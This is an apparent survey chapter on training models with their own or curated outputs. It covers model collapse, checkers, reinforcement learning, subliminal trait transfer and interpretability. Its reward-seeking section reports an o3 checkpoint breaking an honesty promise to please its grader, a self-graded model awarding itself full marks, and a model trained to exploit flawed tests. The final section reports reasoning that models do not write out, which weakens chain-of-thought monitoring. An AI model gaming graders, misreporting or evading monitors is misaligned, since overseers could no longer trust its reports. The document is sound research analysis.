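The largest controlled test comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data were unfiltered web pages. Mistral-7B produced three kinds of synthetic text, and the researchers varied its share from 0% to 100%:

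| Synthetic text | Compared with web pages, when used alone | Best share in a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopedic style | No clear advantage | About 30% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | No clear advantage | About 50% for small models and datasets, about 30% for larger ones |
| New textbook chapters on topics from web pages | Clearly worse | Often below 5% at small scale, higher at large scale |

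With larger datasets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Text generated by an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was more useful than text from a 3-billion-weight version, but text from a 70-billion-weight version was no better than text from the 8-billion-weight version and sometimes worse.

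Kang and colleagues argue that these results contradict the prediction that any synthetic data must eventually harm a model. They fitted curves to the losses to estimate the loss of infinitely large models trained on infinite data, and almost every dataset with synthetic text had a lower estimated loss than web pages alone. These estimates are weak evidence about the limit because they extrapolate from at most 200 billion tokens. A plateau like the one in the regression formula could appear beyond the range of the experiments.

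The two studies also differ in what "real" means. In the theorem, the real training data come from the same distribution as the test data. Kang and colleagues trained on raw web pages but tested on Wikipedia and other collections, so even their real data did not match the test data. In that case, adding cleaner text can help even if it has faults. The rephrased pages also keep much of what people originally wrote, while the textbook chapters keep much less and gave the results closest to the predictions of model collapse.

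For the same reason, a synthetic share of 30% does not mean that 30% of the information came from a model. The percentages are also hard to compare between studies. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) trains models with 300 million weights on a "real" and a "synthetic" stream of text. The synthetic stream includes every original document alongside its rephrased versions, so with one rephrased version per document, half of its documents are real.

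The experiments make it unlikely that a moderate amount of rephrased text does much harm to the average performance of current large models in a single round of pretraining. They do not test what happens when those models generate the training data for the next ones. Kang and colleagues used a fixed generator and trained each model once, so errors could not build up across generations. They also measured average loss, which can hide the disappearance of rare cases. At a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens, high synthetic shares hurt their larger models more than their smaller ones, so it is risky to apply the 30% figure to models hundreds of times larger.

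## What selecting or altering a model's outputs changes

Selection matters as well as the share of real data, because developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They keep programs that pass tests, answers that match a known solution, or pictures that people liked. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a quality filter preserved sentence structure that eroded under a random filter. But the next model also learns the errors and biases of the selection method, so selection may prevent one kind of drift and cause another.

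### When an imperfect checker is good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its single best guess was within 1% of the correct answer for 20.2% of new problems. When it listed 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that close for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the model often failed to pick out a good answer it had produced.

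To find out how well a checker has to pick, Feng and colleagues analysed a task with two possible labels. A generator gets a share p of the labels wrong. The checker keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels are in the majority among those it keeps if (1 − p)·φ is greater than p·ψ, which is the same as

p < p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, and under some conditions on how the data are distributed, a simple classifier trained on the kept labels provably becomes perfect when p is below p* and gets every case wrong when p is above it.

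| Checker | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest tolerable error rate, p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the weak checker keeps 320 correct labels and 240 wrong ones, which is enough. Only the ratio ψ/φ matters, so a checker can discard most of the correct labels as long as it discards wrong ones more often.

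With limited data, the change is less abrupt, and adding more data can do harm if the checker is weak. In one simulation, training on about 10,000 checked examples produced a better classifier than training on more.

Feng and colleagues then trained new transformers on eigenvalues that the first one had calculated. Without a check, even 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times the original number, produced a model worse than the generator. Keeping only answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled accuracy. When they let some wrong answers through at random, the new model still beat the generator as long as p* was above about 0.65, so the checker could pass roughly half of the wrong answers. The generator got about 80% of its answers wrong, so the formula for two labels would have required a p* of 0.8. Wrong eigenvalues probably do less harm because they differ from one another, whereas with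 two labels each example has only one possible wrong answer.

News summaries have no exact right answer, and here a stronger model turned out to be a poor checker. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all of them. They selected some of its summaries in different ways, trained new models on these, and scored the results by how many words they shared with the professional versions:

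- Keeping the summaries closest to the professional ones worked best. An eighth of the synthetic summaries, chosen this way, gave a better model than all of the professional summaries did.
- Keeping those that the generator itself rated most probable gave a model better than the generator.
- Keeping those that a fine-tuned Llama-3 model rated most probable worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator.

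The best method needs a professional summary of every article, so developers cannot use it where they most need synthetic data. The new models learned from articles that the generator had never trained on, which helps explain why the generator's own ratings worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that these ratings favour examples that are easy to learn. They measured p* for each method before training and found that it predicted the ranking well, so developers can use it to test a proposed checker before training a model. However, all of these experiments cover a single round, and a checker that is good enough for one round will repeat its errors in the next.

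### What repeated choice does to variety

People often select outputs by preference rather than by checking whether they are correct. Suppose a model produces two kinds of picture, A and B, equally often, and people keep 60% of A and 40% of B. If each new model exactly learns the proportions among the kept pictures, A's share rises to 60% after one round, and every round of the same selection multiplies the ratio of A to B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After five rounds the ratio is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, so A makes up about 88% of the output. After ten rounds, it makes up about 98%. A mild preference applied repeatedly can therefore remove most of B, even without sampling error.

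Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the general case. They had in mind services such as Midjourney, which offers four images for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and at least one public dataset contains only those enlarged images. In their model of this process, a person sees K samples and picks sample x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward, a number expressing how much people like it. When K is large, one round changes the probability of x to

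pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under pₜ)

After t rounds, the probability of x is its original probability multiplied by e^(t·r(x)) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the picture example, the rewards of A and B differ by log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until only outputs with the highest reward remain. Those outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another, so in this idealised process selection removes only the variety that affects the reward. It also cannot add outputs that the first model never produced. A smaller K slows the process, because no output can become more than K times as probable in one round.

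The prediction was tested with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were selected for further training using a classifier's ratings. When the selection favoured images that the classifier rated as likely aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. A second experiment, closer to what developers might do by accident, favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever they depicted. The classifier was more confident about some categories than others, and the shares of the ten categories became more unequal over the rounds.

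Adding real data limited the damage. In the example with A and B, if half of each training set has the original proportions, A's share settles at about 59% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues mixed real and selected images at two to one and found that the categories stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to stop people who deliberately choose images to steer a model away from what others want.

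### Reinforcement learning as training on selected outputs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming the score is often just 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If s is the model's success rate on a question and p(x) is the probability of output x, the gradient of the success rate is

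∇s = E[R(x) · ∇log p(x)] = s · E[∇log p(x), given that x is right]

R(x) is the score and E is the average over the model's outputs. The last average is the gradient for ordinary training on only the model's own right answers, so a small step of this kind of reinforcement learning changes the weights in the same direction as that training. Practical methods also subtract the average score from each score, so wrong answers change the weights too. This makes the steps less noisy without changing their average direction.

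Ferbach and colleagues found a similar link for learning from human preferences. Such training usually maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of distance from the original model. In the limit of large K, t rounds of selection produce exactly the distribution that maximises this objective with β = 1/t. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a smaller penalty for moving away from the original model.

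Training on selected output is now a large part of how developers make language models. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimated that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computation than pretraining. One model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so this is recursive training in which both weights and data carry over. It works because the grader supplies information that the model's outputs alone do not contain.

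Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of internal features through training in several models. The changes were small and gradual, and most were to features in the later layers that control the format of an answer. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This suggests that training mostly draws out abilities the model already had, much as a good checker found right answers among the 50 candidates for each eigenvalue problem. The paper also cites two groups that reached different conclusions in 2025. Wen and colleagues argued that right-or-wrong rewards do encourage correct reasoning, and Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

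Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the variety of its outputs. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of its attempts and problem B in 5%. Given 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the rate for A to 100% and lowers the rate for B to zero, average accuracy per attempt rises from 27.5% to 50%, but the number of problems the model can solve in 100 attempts falls from two to one. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem would show the rise in average accuracy but not the loss of problems the model could solve with more attempts.

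Variety can shrink even among right answers. Suppose a model gives right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Complete retraining on the right answers alone would give A 80% and B 20%, keeping their ratio at 4. Gradient steps increase the ratio, because the model produces A more often and so training reinforces it more often. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, a step of size 1 raises A's score by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and B's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which increases the ratio to about 4.6.

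According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding right answers narrows a model's output, while penalising wrong ones preserves its variety. A plausible explanation is that making one sampled right answer more likely takes probability from all others, including right answers the model didn't happen to sample, while making a wrong answer less likely leaves more probability for every right one.

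If a model grades itself, no outside information enters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a model with 2 billion weights on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, and asked it to choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Sixty runs from the same starting weights produced 60 different results. Some runs produced claims of humanlike feelings, others produced strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, so their claims about feelings mean little. The range of outcomes still shows that repeated selection amplified small chance differences between the runs, because nothing tied the reward to an independent standard.

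### Pleasing the grader as a learned rule

Even when a grader has an independent standard, training cannot separate "do what the developer wants" from "do what the grader scores highly" in cases the grader scores correctly, because both rules earn the same reward. Only cases where the rules require different behavior can show which one a model has learned, as in Kripke's example of addition and "quus", a rule that matches addition only for small numbers.

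Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what a model takes to be true about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it takes the grader to reward. Their method works as follows:

1. They write two sets of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers a certain style of programming and another authority, such as the users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences.
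2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each authority prefers and never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the style in question. If usage follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is seeking reward.

The test needs documents about two opposing authorities. In early trials with documents about a single authority, models inferred that other authorities would want the same thing, so the results did not show whom the models were trying to please. With two opposing authorities, the test correctly identified the target of three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership.

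They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and breaking the promise would let it complete its task:

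| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | When they describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After reading the first set of documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any. The second set made it mostly honest. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because both mention honesty so often.

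The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the evidence comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, but it indicates that right-or-wrong rewards do not produce reward-seeking in every model.

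The variety of training tasks may explain when models learn to work out what the grader wants. Suppose a model makes a million attempts, spread evenly over its training environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100,000 chances to earn reward if there are ten environments, but only 1,000 if there are 1,000. A rule that works everywhere gets a million chances in both cases. Variety therefore favours general rules over local tricks, and working out what the grader wants is a very general rule.

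*Physics of RL* develops this argument in a mathematical toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over, and this threshold is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Even a very rare tendency can therefore take over if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal, quantitative description of the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare and test arguments about them, most of which have so far been qualitative.

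Developers usually vary the training environments to stop models from relying on shortcuts, and this should work for local shortcuts. It does not help against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also earns full reward in every new environment. Højmark and colleagues also found that training on cheating makes the problem worse. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flawed tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

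The same pressure can also spread rules that developers want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness over 100 training steps. The traits also improved in subject areas left out of training, which replicated an earlier result from OpenAI. Two other models improved much less. Success on such tests alone doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that tries to satisfy graders would also do well on them.

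### Filtering by origin and by confidence

Developers can also select text by whether a person or a model wrote it. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* tests a way to do this when nobody has labelled the synthetic text. A small classifier estimates the probability that each passage is machine-written, and these estimates, after correction for overconfidence, determine how often the passage appears in the training set. This prevented collapse in two small language models, and it improved their performance when there was enough human writing.

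An imperfect detector can still be useful. If 30% of a collection is human writing, and a detector keeps 95% of the human text but only 20% of the machine text, the human share rises to about 67%, above the one-half threshold that Turgeman and Tirer found for learning at the normal rate. The benefit shrinks as machine text becomes harder to recognise, and disappears when the detector keeps both kinds at the same rate. Filtering by origin differs from filtering by quality because it also discards correct synthetic answers and keeps human mistakes.

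In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) change the loss instead of the training set. They observed that a model assigns higher probabilities to its own text than to text it has not seen. They therefore exclude from the loss every token to which the model already assigns a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9.

A bell curve illustrates why this can help. If biased sampling shrinks the variance by 10% in each generation, discarding the most central 10% of the samples raises it by about 11% and nearly cancels the loss. The correction has to match the bias, though. Discarding the central 20% instead would make the variance grow by about 12% per generation, tripling it in ten generations.

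Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the older text and the researchers added one new batch of human writing, so the human-written share of the text fell from 100% to about 15%. Models trained with a new loss function tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed.

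This is nearly the opposite of the self-selection that worked for news summaries, which kept the generator's most confident outputs. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Confident outputs tend to be easy to learn from and can raise average quality in a single round, but repeated training on them removes less typical outputs.

### Traits that pass through a filter

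All of these methods rely on some visible property of the outputs, such as correctness, appeal or apparent origin. They can miss traits that outputs pass from one model to another, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. As Xie and Hu recount, the researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls, either by fine-tuning it or through its prompt. The student, a fresh copy of the teacher's original model, acquired the preference from filtered teacher outputs unrelated to owls. The effect also appeared with computer code or written reasoning as the data, but not when teacher and student came from different original models.

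A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and suppose that one small step of training on the trait moves the teacher by Δ. On an unrelated input x, the teacher's output then changes by about J(x)·Δ, where J(x) lists how much the output changes with each weight. If the student, still at θ₀, takes a small step to match the teacher's outputs, its weights move by

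δ = η · Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

Here η is the step size and the sum runs over the training inputs. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply its movement by the teacher's:

Δ · δ = η · Σ ‖J(x)Δ‖²

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The teacher's step went in the direction that reduces the loss on the trait, so the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

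For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, w₁ and w₂, that start at zero. The trait equals w₁, and the answer to every unrelated question is w₁ + w₂. Training on the trait moves the teacher to (0.1, 0), so its unrelated answers rise from 0 to 0.1. A student that learns to give the answer 0.1 changes both weights equally and ends at (0.05, 0.05). It acquires half of the teacher's trait without seeing any examples of it. In a student with a different architecture, whose unrelated answer is w₂ − w₁, the same training would lead to (−0.05, 0.05) and lower the trait to −0.05.

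The argument guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be negligible if the unrelated outputs hardly depend on the weights that the trait changed. The proof also covers only small steps and exact outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text. It gives no reason to expect transfer between models with different starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between unrelated models, so shared weights cannot be the only route. Perhaps models trained on similar human text learn similar associations, which would let one model pick up traces of a trait from another's outputs.

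Xie and Hu note that the original experiments cover only one step from teacher to student and leave open whether traits survive several. Results from Roe and colleagues suggest that traits often fade when every generation restarts from the same model, although those experiments used text that openly expressed the trait. Even after one step, a developer who removes every passage that mentions a trait from synthetic data cannot be sure that the next model will lack it. Using a student from a different model family reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

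## Whether networks become harder to interpret

If a model can acquire a trait from text that never mentions it, reading the text won't reveal what the model has learned. The claim that repetition makes networks harder to interpret is broader. It can mean that simple rules predict a network's outputs less well, that its internal features are harder to name, or that its written reasoning is harder to follow. Each can happen without the others, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

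### Predicting outputs with simple rules

The clearest support for the claim comes from networks' outputs. In the language models that Michaelov and colleagues studied, word frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning accounted for nearly all of the variation in predictions early in training, but much less later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' inner workings, describes this as part of networks' general tendency to learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones.

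The falling fit shows that these statistics describe less of the behaviour, but another short description may have replaced them. A model that had learned exact subtraction would complete "226 − 68 =" with 158. Word statistics would predict that answer badly, since few texts contain this calculation, but a one-line rule would predict it perfectly. Similarly, in Chan and colleagues' experiments, the countries' true areas came to predict choices that familiarity no longer explained.

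The early rules are also less simple than they sound. "Choose the word that most often follows this one" is a short instruction, but applying it requires a table of how often each word follows another, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs.

A network can become much easier to describe during training, as happened with one that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. The network first memorised 3,831 answers, each a number from 0 to 112. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to write down, so the full list takes about 26,000 bits. The trigonometric algorithm that replaced the list can be described with a few lines of formulas and a choice of five frequencies out of 56, and specifying that choice takes about 22 bits. These figures cover only what the network computes, and explaining how its weights carry out the computation takes longer. For several thousand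 epochs between memorising the answers and relying on the algorithm alone, the network held both, so a complete description had to include both and the network was harder to explain than before or after.

Results on ordinary arithmetic are less encouraging. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B kept adding heuristic neurons until training ended, so a full list of them would have kept getting longer. Barez and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to the pretraining of large language models.

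Researchers report a different sign that outputs become less familiar. Language models assign a probability to each word, and people tend to read improbable words more slowly. A model's probabilities match human reading times best around the stage of training when several parts of the network take on specialised roles. After that the match gets worse, although the model continues to improve at predicting text. Its predictions therefore move away from those of human readers, which could make its behaviour less intuitive even if a precise rule describes it.

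### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Researchers can only tell whether features become harder to name if they can recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. This is difficult because further training can change the direction a network uses to represent a property. A tool fitted to one checkpoint therefore works less well on another.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Separate autoencoders for separate checkpoints would produce separate lists of features with no link between them. A crosscoder solves this by producing one list for all the checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining:

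1. They ran the same text through two or three checkpoints of a model and recorded the activity x in the middle layer of each.
2. The crosscoder combined these records into a single list f of up to 16,384 feature strengths, none of them negative.
3. From this one list, it reconstructed the activity of every checkpoint c. Each checkpoint had its own vector dᵢ for every feature i, so a feature could point in a different direction, or have a different length, at each stage.
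4. Training reduced the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

loss = Σ over checkpoints of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖ )

Here x̂ is the reconstruction. If a feature's vector has length 3 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one, the late checkpoint accounts for a quarter of the combined length, so the feature mostly belongs to the early one. A feature with equal lengths is shared, and one whose length is near zero at the early checkpoint emerged between the two checkpoints.

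A network may represent a feature strongly without using it for the task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each feature helps the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "the women". They estimated how much the gap between the two forms' log-probabilities would change if the feature were set to zero. They then divided the feature's effect at each checkpoint by its total across all checkpoints, so effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would give shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

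They applied the method to three models with about 1 billion weights each. One of them, Pythia-1B, chose verb forms little better than chance after 128 million tokens, and was right more than 90% of the time after 4 billion. Its accuracy then stayed about the same up to 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing:

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
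|---|---|---|---|
| The token "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular tokens faded, as did many features that the researchers could not name. Detectors for grammatical classes emerged, some long after accuracy had stopped rising. Most of the important features persisted from 4 billion tokens to the end of training. A few mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all in between. These were generally hard to interpret and often responded to random tokens, punctuation or line breaks. OLMo-1B changed similarly over a longer period, and new detectors, such as one for plural nouns describing jobs or skills, were still emerging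 as it approached 3 trillion tokens.

The third model, BLOOM-1B, had learned from text in many languages. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature that responded to the main verb of a sentence, but only in English. Later it relied more on features that served several languages. One feature, present at both 6 and 55 billion tokens, responded to words for "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. Bayazit and colleagues also counted how many of the ten most important features for choosing a verb form were the same across languages. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy hardly changed after 55 billion. There was less to explain because one feature had replaced several separate ones.

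Hindi and Arabic merged less with the other languages. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or brackets. A Hindi verb can agree with its object as well as its subject, and the important features for Hindi carried more information about the object and the form of the verb.

Longer pretraining seems to have made these features easier to name. The improvement comes from the loss of features that nobody could name, and from names that cover more cases. Moving from tokens to grammar doesn't by itself make a feature easier to name, because "detects -ans" is already a good name. Barez and colleagues review other studies with similar findings. In those studies, features for single tokens and surface statistics form first and more abstract ones later, and a feature's activity often starts out noisy and becomes coherent.

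These results call for caution because the names depend on the researchers' judgement, the crosscoders covered only one layer, and the tests covered only one area of grammar. The estimates of importance use gradients and don't strictly establish causes. Crosscoders can also make a feature look new when it isn't. Barez and colleagues trace some of these errors to penalties similar to the one in the formula above, and others to features that have only changed direction. They recommend treating any feature that appears in only one model as a hypothesis to test further. Some of the turnover in the table may therefore be an artefact, especially for features with a share close to 0 or 1.

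### Whether single neurons can be read directly

All of this assumes that researchers have to extract features before they can interpret a network, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. If that were right, learning more concepts with the same number of neurons would make each neuron harder to interpret.

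In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now says this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

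Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

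The essay also describes a neuron that, during training, first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron might seem to respond to unrelated things, but earlier checkpoints could show how one response grew out of another. On this account, longer training makes a neuron's description longer but not arbitrary, and a record of the neuron's history makes it easier to understand.

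In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A similar project in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. The tools have also improved since then, so the comparison cannot show that networks themselves have become easier to interpret. The figures also depend on how many of a neuron's weak responses are counted. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study co-written by Cammarata, reports that neurons are active on few inputs, that short descriptions fit them, and that their activity is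 predictable.

Critics are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not directly contradict each other, because a researcher could name every neuron in a network and still not know how billions of connections between them produce an answer. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and its strongest results are for image classifiers that are small by current standards.

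### What retraining does to features

During pretraining, text from the same source reinforces the features that emerge. When a network moves to a new task, the features it learned for the old task may lose that reinforcement. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting as changes in individual features and in how later layers use them (*Putting a Face to Forgetting*, 2026).

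They represent feature i as a vector φᵢ in a layer's activity, whose length gives the strength with which the layer encodes it. The layer has limited room, and they measure how much of it belongs to one feature alone:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. Take two features of length 1:

- If they are perpendicular, each has a capacity of 1, and later layers can read either one without interference.
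- If one rotates until they are 60 degrees apart, both capacities fall to 0.8. Masip and colleagues call this overlap.
- If one of the overlapping features also shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. They call this fading. A feature that overlaps with no other keeps its full capacity until it vanishes.

Later layers cannot restore lost capacity, but a network can also forget without losing capacity. Suppose a later layer reads a feature along a fixed direction, and the feature rotates 60 degrees away from that direction. The layer now receives half the original signal. The information is still there, and retraining only the later layer would recover it.

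If a feature has only changed direction, an old explanation of the network gives the wrong direction for it, but a researcher can find the feature again. Overlap between features makes the network itself harder to interpret, and also makes it harder for the network's later layers to separate the features. If a feature has faded completely, researchers have one fewer to explain.

To work out when each change happens, Masip and colleagues analysed a simple linear model that reads its features along a direction w to produce an answer. For a new task, the average change in a feature after one training step can be written as

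Δφᵢ = η · E[(y − ŷ) · fᵢ] · w

Here η is the step size, y the correct answer, ŷ the model's answer, fᵢ the strength of the feature in the input, and E an average over inputs. If the new task never activates a feature, fᵢ is always zero and the feature doesn't change, unless weight decay shrinks it. A feature that the new task activates moves along w whenever the model's errors are related to it. It moves most when it used to count towards an answer and now counts against it. Training does nothing to preserve the capacity of a feature that is active but useless for the new task.

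In simulations with five tasks in a row, forgetting was worst when all features were active in every task but only some were useful in each. It was mildest when tasks used separate features. Reading the layer along more directions at once increased forgetting, because it left fewer directions in which a feature could stay undisturbed. Adding more layers also increased forgetting.

They then trained a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as most language models, on CIFAR-10 photographs, two categories at a time. They used a crosscoder to track the five most important features of each task. As the network learned new tasks, its accuracy on old ones fell. The feature vectors did not overlap much more than before, but many became shorter.

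To check whether the later layers were just reading in the wrong direction, the researchers built a new output layer from the current feature vectors, giving each feature its original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped on the others. Fading therefore seems to have been the main cause. In two earlier layers, features gained capacity as training continued.

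This small experiment gives little support to the idea that successive rounds of training make a network's features overlap more. The result may depend on the set-up, in which the network had a separate output layer for each pair of categories. When the network instead had to distinguish all the categories seen so far, its features overlapped more. Masip and colleagues call the case study preliminary and have not tested how much the results depend on the crosscoder.

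### Networks that learn from model output

These experiments followed single networks trained mostly on human text or real photographs, so they do not measure what recursive training does to features. Crosscoders can compare networks with different designs and starting weights, so they could in principle compare networks from different generations.

Model outputs suggest that later generations might be easier to describe. In Guo and colleagues' chain of language models, regular verb forms gradually replaced irregular ones, and a rule without exceptions is easier to explain than one with many. A model whose output has lost its rare cases may likewise need fewer features. If so, collapse would make a network both simpler and worse, and being easy to explain would not show that a network works well. This inference from behaviour is uncertain because a network can keep features that its output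 no longer shows. For example, the image network that rarely generated glasses could still reconstruct them.

### Reasoning that models write down

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of unwanted behaviour. This monitoring may become less reliable if the text becomes hard to read or if the model does more of the work without writing it out.

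Reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning both harder to read and less faithful to its behaviour. If the grader checks only the final answer, a clear derivation earns the same reward as a string of fragments that reaches the same answer, so the model has no incentive to keep its text readable. A grader that also penalises suspicious reasoning may make the text less faithful, because the model can avoid the penalty either by changing its behaviour or by changing only what it writes.

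Reports from developers support the concern about reasoning that models don't write out. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

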